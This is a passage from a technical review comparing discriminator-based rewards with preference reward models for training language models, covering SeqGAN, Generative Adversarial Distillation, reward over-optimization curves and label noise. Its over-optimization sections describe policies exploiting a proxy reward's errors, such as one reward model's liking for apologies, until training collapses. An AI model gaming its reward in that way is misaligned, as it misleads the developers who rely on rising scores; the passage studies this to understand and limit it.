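The problem persisted as generators improved. *ColdGANs* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2020) cites studies from 2019 and 2020 in which discriminators recognized machine-written articles and summaries about 97% of the time. In the paper's own tests, accuracy increased as the discriminator saw more of each text, as one would expect if small differences at each word add up over a long response.

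### The comparison with likelihood training

By 2018, several successors to SeqGAN had reported better scores. Caccia and colleagues showed that most of these comparisons had measured the quality of individual texts but not their variety, so a generator that kept repeating one good sentence could get an excellent score.

Caccia and colleagues made the point with SeqGAN's own synthetic benchmark, which uses a recurrent network with random weights as the source of "real" sequences. It measures how improbable the generated sequences are under that network, so lower scores are better. SeqGAN had scored 8.74, and the best of its successors 6.91. An ordinary likelihood-trained model scored 9.40. When the researchers lowered that model's sampling temperature, which makes it choose its most likely words more often, its score fell to 5.50. At a temperature close to zero it scored 4.58, by producing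 practically the same sequence every time.

To compare models fairly, "Language GANs Falling Short" varied each model's temperature and plotted quality against variety. It also built a GAN from SeqGAN and later improvements to it, and tried 300 configurations. The likelihood-trained model, which got a sixth as many trials, beat every GAN trained by reinforcement learning at every level of variety, on both synthetic data and news text. The variety of a GAN's output dropped sharply as soon as adversarial training began. The best GANs were the ones the discriminator changed least, because they had the lowest learning rates and a long initial phase of likelihood training.

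This result fits the weakness view quite well, although it is often taken as the end of text GANs. Caccia and colleagues blamed the difficulty of using reinforcement learning to optimize a generator that produces separate words, and left open that adversarial training might eventually succeed. They tested complete training recipes but not whether a discriminator could rank several outputs of one generator, so a good discriminator with a poor training algorithm would have failed in the same way.

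### What has changed since

Holders of the weakness view point to five differences between those systems and recent ones:

- Policies now start from pretrained language models, whose text is much closer to the demonstrations. Discriminators start from such models too, and can draw on more than surface features.
- Newer reinforcement learning algorithms limit how far one update can move the policy, and GRPO compares responses to the same prompt.
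- A KL penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the discriminator has trained.
- A warm-up phase trains the policy and the discriminator on demonstrations before reinforcement learning begins.
- The two models are of similar size, so neither easily outpaces the other.

Pretraining was the first of these researchers tried, and it was not enough by itself. Wu, Li and Yu (2021), in *TextGAIL*, report that adding large pretrained models to the earlier adversarial methods did not work, because the updates were too noisy and the old architectures did not suit the task. Their generator was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and their discriminator was RoBERTa, a pretrained model with 125 million. They warmed up the generator on human text and switched to proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The discriminator compared a real and a generated text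 for the same prompt. They also mixed human-written texts into the generator's training with a fixed high reward, which works much like continued supervised training.

Human raters then compared TextGAIL with a GPT-2 trained only on likelihood, making 500 judgements per task. When the task was to write a sentence from a few given words, raters preferred TextGAIL 60% of the time and the other model 35%. For story endings, the figures were 61% and 23%. Raters had no significant preference on the two tasks without a prompt, image captions and news sentences. Wu and colleagues suggest that raters struggle to compare two unrelated sentences, and that the discriminator gives more useful rewards when both texts answer the same prompt.

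Scialom and colleagues attributed the problem to how the generator samples its training texts. They used T5-small, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters, as both generator and discriminator, and trained it to summarize news. Ordinary sampling sometimes picks very unlikely words, and a discriminator trained on such samples learned to spot these mistakes, giving the samples an average probability of 0.23 of being human. When the same generator always picked its most likely next word, the discriminator gave the result 0.76, close to the 0.79 it gave real human text, so it could barely distinguish the generator's most probable output from human writing.

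They sampled at low temperature, so that both models trained on texts the generator was more likely to produce, and reweighted the updates to correct for the change in sampling. With ordinary sampling, a GAN that started from a pretrained model scored 36.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, while likelihood training scored 40.4. With a temperature of 0.2, the GAN scored 40.7. The best configuration also improved BART, a stronger model with 400 million parameters, but only from 40.9 to 41.1.

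These gains are small, and the summarization scores measure overlap with a human reference. But the gains show that the earlier failures were not inevitable, since changing the sampling method while keeping the same label moved the results from clearly worse to slightly better.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

The best evidence for the weakness view is the work of Chi and colleagues from November 2025, which combines all five changes. The usual way to distil a teacher's text into a student is sequence-level knowledge distillation (SeqKD), which simply fine-tunes the student on the teacher's responses. Their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), begins that way and then adds a discriminator:

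1. Collect the teacher's responses to a set of prompts. The main experiments used GPT-5-Chat and 200,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. Make the discriminator from a copy of the student, with an added output layer for the score.
3. Warm up both models for one epoch. The student learns to predict the teacher's responses, while the discriminator learns to score the teacher's response above the student's.
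4. For each prompt, let the student write eight responses, and let the discriminator score them.
5. Turn the raw scores into advantages with GRPO and update the student, with a KL penalty of weight 0.001.
6. Pair each of the eight responses with the teacher's response, and update the discriminator on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for two more epochs.

The whole run takes about 2,400 steps. Training the largest student, which has 14 billion parameters, took about 30 hours on 16 H100 processors. Unlike in SeqGAN, the reward is a raw score that can't flatten near 0 or 1, every response is compared with seven others to the same prompt, and the student could hold a conversation before training began.

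GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each test prompt and scored the student's answer against it. The table gives the average scores on 500 held-out LMSYS-Chat prompts, where the teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before distillation | SeqKD | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
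| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

GAD also beat SeqKD for every student on three other sets of prompts, from sources the students had not trained on. On one of them, Dolly, SeqKD made all three Qwen students slightly worse, while GAD improved them. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, with the two Llama models as students, GAD won seven of eight comparisons with SeqKD.

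Chi and colleagues also asked people to compare responses from three of the GAD-trained students with those of the same models before distillation and after SeqKD. In almost all of these comparisons, the GAD-trained model won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

The evidence suggests that the discriminator does not achieve this by teaching the student to copy the teacher's phrases. The SeqKD version of the 14-billion-parameter student scored lower than the GAD version, even though it shared more short word sequences with the teacher.

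Length is a more serious worry. Judges often favour longer answers, so part of the improvement may come from length. On LMSYS-Chat, the 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 tokens per response after GAD, compared with 319 after SeqKD and 329 for the teacher. All the GAD students wrote longer responses than their SeqKD counterparts. The gap was 94 to 120 tokens for the Qwen models, which gained 1.4 to 1.6 points over SeqKD, and 43 to 75 tokens for the Llama models, which gained 0.5 or 0.6. The scores also have no error bars, which matters most for the half-point gains.

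Even allowing for length, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that source labels can't produce a useful reward. The discriminator was trained without any judgements of quality, yet training on its scores moved five students towards responses that people and GPT-4o preferred. But the experiments compare GAD only with supervised training, so they don't show how it compares with a preference reward model on the same students.

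### Warm-up and model size

Chi and colleagues removed parts of the recipe one at a time, which gives some idea of which changes matter. They tested the warm-up on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student. The last column averages the other three prompt sets.

| Training | LMSYS-Chat | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| SeqKD | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without warm-up for the student | 49.7 | 49.7 |
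| GAD without warm-up for the discriminator | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Skipping the discriminator's warm-up hurt performance the most and eliminated the advantage over SeqKD. Chi and colleagues explain that the discriminator was then too far behind the student to give informative feedback. This directly supports the view that early systems were too weak, since the label and the loss were the same and only the discriminator's training differed.

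Larger discriminators did not help, as they should have if weak discriminators were the main obstacle. A 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, and a 14-billion-parameter one lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's from 50.8 to 50.5, though the second difference is too small to mean much. Chi and colleagues conclude that the two models should be balanced, but they tried no discriminator smaller than the student. Their result fits the older finding that a discriminator can be too good at telling real samples from generated ones, and it makes the discriminator's lack of scale a less convincing explanation. They report no similar test of the KL penalty, so its contribution to GAD is unknown.

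The student's warm-up matters for a different reason. Chi and colleagues write that without it, the discriminator could easily tell student from teacher early in training, and the large gap between the two distributions weakened the feedback. This is effectively the rival explanation, though they don't call it that. Warm-up helps by bringing the student closer to the teacher before training starts to use the discriminator's scores.

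However, the student that skipped the warm-up still gained a point on LMSYS-Chat and 1.4 points on the other prompts compared with the untrained model. Apparently, a modern chat model that has never seen GPT-5-Chat's answers is close enough to them for a discriminator to provide some useful reward. SeqGAN's half-trained generator was too far from real text for that. Pretraining would then have helped mainly by bringing a model's output closer to the text it was meant to imitate. On this reading, the early systems failed partly because they were weak, but weakness mattered because source labels give little useful reward when the output is far from the target, as the rival view holds.

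## The view that preference scores fade too

On this view, preference scorers also become less informative as responses move away from those they were trained on, so the two kinds of label differ only in degree. A preference reward model learns from comparisons between responses that some policy has already written, and reinforcement learning then moves the policy away from those responses. Both scorers are informative only for a limited range of responses, and the preference scorer's range happens to include the policy's responses when training begins.

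The earlier derivation showed that preferences recover the judge's utility whatever the policy, but it assumed that this utility is stable and that the scorer has enough flexibility and data to represent it. People who hold this view reply that real reward models never fully meet these conditions. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds that a reward model scores each response relative to the other responses in its training data, so its scores depend on the policy that produced those responses.

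### Over-optimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can move before a preference score stops being useful. They introduce discriminators and reward models together, as two examples of learned stand-ins that damage the true objective when a policy optimizes them too hard. Human judgements would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the judge:

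1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses.
2. The "gold" judge labelled 100,000 pairs, always favouring the response it scored higher.
3. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs.
4. They optimized the policy against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N sampling, and tracked the gold judge's score.

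The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, the gain in gold score followed these curves:

Best-of-N: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly further optimization reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain from best-of-N peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, and falls to zero at 16 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, then confirmed its predictions with N up to 60,000.

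Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but repeating the same ones four times didn't. A larger policy gained less from the same proxy than a smaller one did, and it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but didn't raise the gold score at a given distance from that point. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty makes the scorer's limits harder to see by keeping the policy where the scorer is still reliable.

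Random error in the scores can't explain the decline alone. Suppose the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent error, and both are normally distributed. True quality then rises by a fixed fraction of each gain in the score, equal to the variance of true quality divided by the total variance of the score. If true quality and error have equal variance, that fraction is one half. True quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to drift, in which the policy moves to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after longer answers stop being better.

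### Why more comparisons help so little

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters, which labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each proxy, they recorded the highest true gain from best-of-N sampling with N up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in log M fit almost as well as the square-root curve.

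The formula comes from a simplified model in which true quality follows a normal distribution. Measured in standard deviations of true quality, the gain can't exceed

√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data from 3.77 to 5.16. That is a gain of 37% for 500 times as many labels. The useful KL divergence also grows only with the logarithm of M, and a policy that goes further risks exploiting the scorer's errors. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by selecting or reweighting finished responses, not by training a policy.

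Extra comparisons from the starting policy may also be the wrong kind. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if a reward model is too simple to match the judge everywhere, fitting it to the starting policy's responses gives an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy. Even unlimited data from the starting policy wouldn't correct the error.

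A trained policy mostly produces responses that were rare before training. If the original policy's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the KL penalty's weight β is 0.1, about 63% of the trained policy's responses come from the highest-scoring tenth of the original responses. Only 1% of random pairs from the original policy would have both responses in that tenth.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated that a scorer wrong only about the best responses looks adequate while the policy stays close to its starting point, but the policy's win rate collapses as it moves away. A scorer that ranks only the top 10% correctly comes close to the best possible win rate at moderate distances. Stronger models can supply more of these top responses, but the researchers warn that a reward model trained naively on them may learn superficial features. Discriminators have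 the same weakness, so switching to preference labels doesn't remove it when the responses come from another source.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simple case of over-optimization. A reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed.

The most direct evidence that preference scores fade comes from *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024). Dou and colleagues sampled two responses to each of 1,000 prompts at different stages of reinforcement learning and measured the difference in reward within each pair. The variance of these differences shrank as training went on, and they conclude that the reward model was losing its ability to distinguish responses. But the variance would also shrink if the policy's responses became less varied, because similar responses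 should get similar scores. Telling the two explanations apart would require a judge to rank the same pairs.

### Accurate scores with too little spread

A reward model can rank every response correctly and still make training very slow, because tiny differences in reward produce tiny updates when the algorithm doesn't standardize rewards.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turn this into a theorem. Let V be the variance of the reward among the initial policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

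V^(−1/3)

If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The bound applies to true quality as well as to the reward used in training. A small initial gradient alone wouldn't prove the bound, because the gradient might grow quickly. Razin and colleagues show that low variance also keeps the higher derivatives small, so the policy can't quickly leave the flat region. The theorem assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps.

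The experiment tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model as the source of true quality. Five new reward models differed in how many of their training comparisons used the policy's own responses, with the rest coming from UltraFeedback. A sixth ranked everything correctly but was deliberately built to compress the differences in reward. All the rewards were on a common scale.

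| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True quality | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

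The perfectly accurate reward with compressed scores improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.982 with the gain in the training reward and at 0.834 with the gain in true quality. Accuracy on the policy's responses correlated at −0.283 with the gain in true quality, while an average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with it, at 0.940. These correlations come from only a few reward models.

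For the first couple of passes, one learned reward worked better than training directly on true quality. But with longer training, true quality levelled off sooner under learned rewards and sometimes fell.

The table supports the claim that preference scorers work best near their training data. When that data included none of the policy's own responses, the variance was half as large and accuracy on those responses was lower, even though accuracy on UltraFeedback was at its highest. But a scorer with high variance isn't necessarily informative. All five trained models' scores varied more across the policy's responses than true quality did, yet the models ranked at most 66% of pairs correctly, so much of that variation must have been error. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate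 for true quality to improve as much.

The main experiment used an algorithm that subtracts an average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would undo a uniform compression of the rewards, so the slowdown should matter less with GRPO. However, Razin and colleagues report that their theory's implications also hold for GRPO.

*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark of reward models' accuracy, offers further evidence that a reward model's usefulness depends on the policy. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated with performance in best-of-N sampling at 0.87. In reinforcement learning, results were much worse when the reward model and the policy started from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy.

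### Noise in close comparisons

Preference labels are also noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early assistant. The labellers who supplied its training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a separate group agreed on 77.3%, where guessing would give 50%. Reward models were right 72.4% of the time when predicting the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on, and 69.6% of the time for other labellers.

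It isn't clear how good a reward model with 72.4% accuracy is. Labellers agree with each other 72.6% of the time. If every labeller picks the better response with the same probability on every pair, that probability is about 84%. A perfect scorer would then match about 84% of the labels, and the reward model falls well short. But the labellers would agree about equally often if 55% of the pairs were toss-ups and they were unanimous on the rest. A perfect scorer could then match only about 73% of the labels, and the reward model would be close to the highest accuracy possible.

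Real comparisons lie somewhere between these extremes, and noise increases as the two responses get closer in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap in utility determines how often a judge picks the better response:

| Gap in utility | Judge picks the better response | Two judges agree | Votes needed for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 3 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 11 |
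| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | about 43 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 50% | about 1,100 |

Responses from a single policy are often close in quality. When Aouad and colleagues added Bradley-Terry noise to 300,000 labels for pairs of responses from one model, 33.6% of the labels changed to favour the worse response. The noise was simulated, so the figure depends on the scale of the judge's scores, but it suggests how unreliable individual labels can be for the comparisons that GRPO needs.

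Human data also support this view. *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for following instructions, recruited people who had labelled at least nine out of ten easy pairs correctly. On the benchmark's own pairs, their agreement ranged from 59.5% to 74.3%, depending on the type of task.

Some recent datasets report much higher agreement, partly because of how their makers select the labels. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgements on each of more than 40,000 pairs. They kept only the three judgements that agreed most and removed pairs on which even those differed widely. They then measured agreement at 0.890 on weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The two responses in each pair also came from different models, which probably made many comparisons easier. Agreement was lowest, at 0.857, in the multilingual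 part, where judgements clustered near a tie. A different company supplied the labellers for that part, which may also have lowered agreement.

As a policy improves and its responses become more alike, new comparisons should become noisier. The judge's utility may still differ between responses, but measuring the difference takes more labels.

### Nearly certain preferences

Very easy comparisons cause a different problem. If a judge always prefers A to B, the Bradley-Terry model can't fit that preference exactly with any finite gap between the two scores, because the sigmoid reaches 1 only at infinity. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, just as a discriminator's loss does when real and fake data never overlap.

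Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, show that an infinite gap between the scores of A and B overrides the KL penalty. The best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(gap/β), where β is the weight of the penalty, so an infinite gap reduces the probability of B to zero however large β is.

Small samples can make an uncertain preference look certain. If judges prefer A 80% of the time, the correct gap between the two scores is log 4, about 1.39. But three judges will all pick A about 51% of the time, and a single judgement is always unanimous. In practice, reward models don't reach the infinite scores that unanimous judgements imply, because developers limit their training. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues consider this underfitting an important protection. Direct Preference Optimization lacks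 it because it trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Even a finite gap between scores can obscure smaller differences. Suppose four responses score 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. Their GRPO advantages are about 1.18, 0.51, −0.17 and −1.52. If the worst response scores −20 instead, the advantages become 0.63, 0.58, 0.52 and −1.73. The update now mostly teaches the policy to avoid the worst response and hardly distinguishes the other three from one another.

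Preference labels can saturate much as real-versus-fake labels do, because easy pairs carry little information about finer distinctions. The developer can ask the judge to compare responses closer in quality, but the labels will then be noisier.

### A wrong estimate and a flat target

Defenders of the label explanation can accept all these results and still reject the comparison with discriminators. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold judge's scores still distinguished between responses after true quality had peaked, so its preferences could still have corrected the proxy's failed estimate. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found that fresh labels in each round reduced over-optimization, although some remained after four rounds.

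A discriminator's target, by contrast, becomes the same for every response once the policy matches the demonstrations, and collecting new source labels doesn't change this. Any remaining differences in its scores are noise. An over-optimized preference scorer can still give responses clearly different scores, as the one that rewarded apologies did, but those differences push the policy in the wrong direction. The developer may not notice, because the reward keeps rising.

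A preference target also becomes flat if the judge finds all the policy's responses equally good, though that can happen well above the demonstrator's level. Long before then, the differences between responses may be too small to measure. If settling one comparison takes more than 1,000 votes from the judge, a developer with an ordinary budget gains little from knowing that a true difference exists.

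The experiments with gold judges also treat the judge's preferences as the truth. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labellers may choose responses that only appear to do what they want. If they do, new comparisons would repeat the error.

Finally, the reply doesn't cover discriminators early in training, which fail because they estimate the log-density ratio badly. A preference scorer that has drifted too far from its training data fails for a similar reason. The two kinds of scorer differ in kind only as the policy approaches the demonstrations.

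## Can a discriminator rank outputs of the same model?

A discriminator learns to separate demonstrations from policy responses, but GRPO uses its scores only to compare policy responses with each other. People who attribute poor early results to weak systems expect a well-trained discriminator to do both, while those who attribute them to the real-versus-fake label expect it to do little more than identify the source of a response.

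Even an ideal discriminator can be much better at distinguishing demonstrations from policy responses than at ranking the policy's responses by quality. Suppose formatting and quality are independent within each source and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Demonstrations average 3 points higher on formatting and 1 point higher on quality. The discriminator's score, the log-density ratio, is then three times the formatting score plus the quality score, apart from a constant. This score is higher for a random demonstration than for a random policy response 99% of the time. Among the policy's own responses, its correlation with quality is only 0.32, because formatting accounts for nine tenths of its variance.

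If the developer hides formatting from the discriminator, its AUC drops from 0.99 to 0.76, but its correlation with quality rises to 1, so it becomes a better reward signal even though it is a worse classifier.

### Eight features and a reranking test

Wiliński and colleagues tested one scorer on both jobs. In their method, PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), the discriminator never sees the text itself. It sees eight numbers for each response:

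- a helpfulness rating and a harmlessness rating, which Google's Gemma 3 27B model gives on a scale from 1 to 10;
- the shares of five topics, which a statistical model infers from the words in the response;
- the length in tokens.

The discriminator is a logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all. A developer can see how much each term contributes to the score.

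GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, answering each prompt once for an adult and once for a child. The policy was GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Each audience had its own discriminator, which learned from 1,600 demonstrations.

For the reranking test, GPT-OSS-20B wrote 16 candidate responses to each of 400 new prompts per audience. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, compared the candidate the discriminator ranked highest with a different one picked at random. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

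| Audience | AUC | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.833 | 185 | 157 | 58 | 54.1% (48.8–59.3) |
| Child | 0.910 | 198 | 118 | 84 | 62.7% (57.2–67.8) |

The adult result is compatible with picking at random. As a rough guide, if scores and quality follow bell curves and the judge always recognizes the better response, a win rate of 54.1% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.08 between score and quality, and 62.7% to about 0.24. If the judge made mistakes, the real correlations would be higher.

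Wiliński and colleagues suggest another explanation for the low win rates. They looked through the candidates and found little variety, so choosing among them may not have helped much, whatever the scorer. Having a preference reward model choose from the same candidates would test this. If its choices also won about 58% of the time, the average for the two audiences, the candidates would explain the low win rates.

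Low variety would be only a partial excuse, however, because a reward for GRPO has to work on groups at least as uniform as these candidates. The candidates came from eight variants of each prompt and a range of temperatures, whereas a GRPO group usually comes from one prompt at one temperature.

A further control suggests that the discriminator relied partly on which model wrote the text. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sides, once with the instructions used for the demonstrations and once with neutral ones, the AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 for the original task with both audiences pooled. Some of the drop may have occurred because GPT-5.1's neutral answers were probably better than GPT-OSS-20B's. But some features, such as topic, could easily differ between two models and hardly vary among one model's answers to the same prompt.

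The test also doesn't isolate what source labels contribute, because two of the eight features are a judge's ratings. The source labels only determine how to weigh those ratings against each other and against topic and length. To see whether this weighting helps, Wiliński and colleagues also trained policies on the plain average of the two ratings. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the original model, excluding ties.

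| Policy and starting point | Average of the ratings | PARED |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, original model | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 73.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B, original model | 68.4% | 51.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on the demonstrations | 75.9% | 61.8% |

The weights learned from source labels helped in one case, made no difference in another and hurt in both Gemma runs. PARED is therefore weak evidence that source labels can be used to rank a model's outputs, although its discriminators recognized the source well.

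### How often the scores bunch together

PARED's reranking test scored finished responses with a fixed discriminator. Cui and colleagues examined a complete run of Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), in which the discriminator reads the full text and keeps training alongside the student. The student was Qwen2.5 3B and the teacher was GPT-5. The run produced 192,000 groups of eight responses over 1,500 steps.

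The ratio for each group is the standard deviation of its scores divided by the standard deviation of all scores at that step. A ratio of 0.15 means the group's scores vary 15% as much as scores do overall.

| Part of the run | Groups below 0.15 | Groups below 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 steps | 8.57% | 15.73% |
| Middle 500 steps | 8.69% | 16.04% |
| Last 500 steps | 8.48% | 14.73% |

The proportions barely changed, so there was no gradual collapse as the student approached the teacher. About 85% of groups stayed above both thresholds, which is evidence against the discriminator giving all the policy's responses the same score. In the remaining groups, however, GRPO may be turning noise into full-sized updates.

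Larger samples helped only slightly. In a run with a 1-billion-parameter student, doubling the number of responses per prompt reduced the share of groups below 0.15 from 7.98% to 6.83%. The student's benchmark score rose from 42.57 to 42.71.

A wide spread doesn't prove that the other groups received useful scores, as Razin and colleagues showed experimentally for preference reward models. A better test is whether training improves when the discriminator's ranking influences it more.

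### Forcing the scores apart

Cui and colleagues propose a correction with two parts. While the discriminator trains, they add a penalty that counteracts the loss's pressure towards equal scores. It works as follows:

1. Sort the eight scores in a group.
2. Set eight targets, spaced like a typical sample from a bell curve around the group's mean. They lie about 0.16, 0.49, 0.89 and 1.53 above and below it.
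3. Average the squared differences between the sorted scores and the targets, multiply by 0.01, and add the result to the Bradley-Terry loss.

The average squared difference is about 0.85 if all eight scores are equal and zero if they match the targets, regardless of which response gets which score. The penalty therefore contains no information about quality. It forces the discriminator to spread out its scores, but their order has to come from the source labels.

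The other part changes how scores become advantages. After standardizing a group's scores, the algorithm raises each score's absolute value to the power 1.5, keeps its original sign, and standardizes again. For four responses with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the advantages change from 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 to about 1.39, 0.27, −0.27 and −1.39. The order stays the same, but the best and worst responses get more weight.

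With both parts in place, the share of groups below 0.15 fell to between 1.3% and 1.9%, and every remaining group consisted of eight identical responses. The ranking also became more stable. When Cui and colleagues added 10% noise, the top response stayed first 91.3% of the time, compared with 79.5% under ordinary GAD. This doesn't show that the ranking is accurate, because a scorer that ranked responses by length could be just as stable.

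The benchmark results are better evidence that the discriminator ranks better outputs higher. The table shows scores on held-out LMSYS-Chat prompts after one and two passes of adversarial training, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge.

| Method | 3B student, one pass | 3B student, two passes | 1.5B student, one pass | 1.5B student, two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | 48.44 | 48.52 | 46.05 | 46.37 |
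| Spread penalty only | 47.52 | 49.60 | 46.40 | 47.38 |
| Power step only | 48.88 | 48.95 | 46.44 | 46.69 |
| Both | 50.19 | 50.27 | 47.36 | 47.70 |

The power step improved all four results, although it can't change the order of the responses within a group. If that order had been random, giving more weight to its extremes shouldn't have helped. But the gains are only 0.3 to 0.4 points and could be due to chance, because Cui and colleagues repeated the judging with different random seeds but didn't repeat the training.

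The spread penalty lowered the larger student's score after one pass and raised it after two, so a wider spread alone doesn't guarantee a better reward. The two parts together gained 1.3 to 1.8 points. Across two teachers, two sets of training prompts and several students, the corrected method beat GAD in all 40 comparisons of average score.

Some of the improvement also appears on benchmarks scored without a judge. On IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, the 3B student's strict accuracy rose from 68.4% with GAD to 71.0% with the correction. On 500 mathematics problems, the 1.5B student's accuracy rose from 44.0% with GAD to 49.6% with the correction. It had scored 46.4% before distillation, so ordinary GAD had lowered its score.

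The correction also largely addresses the concern that GAD's gains come from longer responses. The 3B student's responses averaged 438 tokens with GAD and 328 with the correction, almost exactly the teacher's 329.

The labels and demonstrations were the same with and without the correction, so the source labels evidently carried more usable information about the ranking than ordinary GAD extracted.

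### Putting the model's text on both sides

A discriminator can still rely on style after its scores are spread out. Training it on texts that don't differ in style addresses the problem more directly. Sun and van der Schaar did this in their 2024 comparison of four scorers, described earlier. The useful source-label scorer learned from the outputs of one small model before and after it was fine-tuned on GPT-4's demonstrations.

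The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 generated 42,700 demonstrations for the helpful task but only 25,600 for the harmless task, because its content filter blocked many of those prompts.

Sun and van der Schaar predicted that the worst pairing would be the fine-tuned model against GPT-4. Fine-tuning had already brought the model's quality closer to GPT-4's, so a larger share of the remaining differences would be traits that identify GPT-4, such as verb choice or response format.

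The two versions of the small model share most of their writing patterns, so the discriminator can't use those patterns to tell their outputs apart. But fine-tuning may also have given the small model some of GPT-4's style, which the discriminator could still detect. Sun and van der Schaar therefore describe the mismatch between the two versions as low rather than absent.

The example with formatting and quality shows why a smaller mismatch helps. Suppose fine-tuning raises both by half a point. A discriminator that compares outputs from before and after fine-tuning has an AUC of only 0.69, but its scores correlate with quality at 0.71, compared with 0.32 for the discriminator that compared the policy with the demonstrations.

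GPT-4, acting as the judge, usually preferred the scorer's picks to the fine-tuned model's ordinary responses. The picks won 67.7% of comparisons and lost 17.6% on the harmless task, and won 93.2% and lost 2.9% on the helpful task. The picks of the scorer trained on human preferences won 48.6% on the harmless task and 94.3% on the helpful task. GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations, so it may have favoured responses that resembled its own.

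### Sorting solutions by their answers

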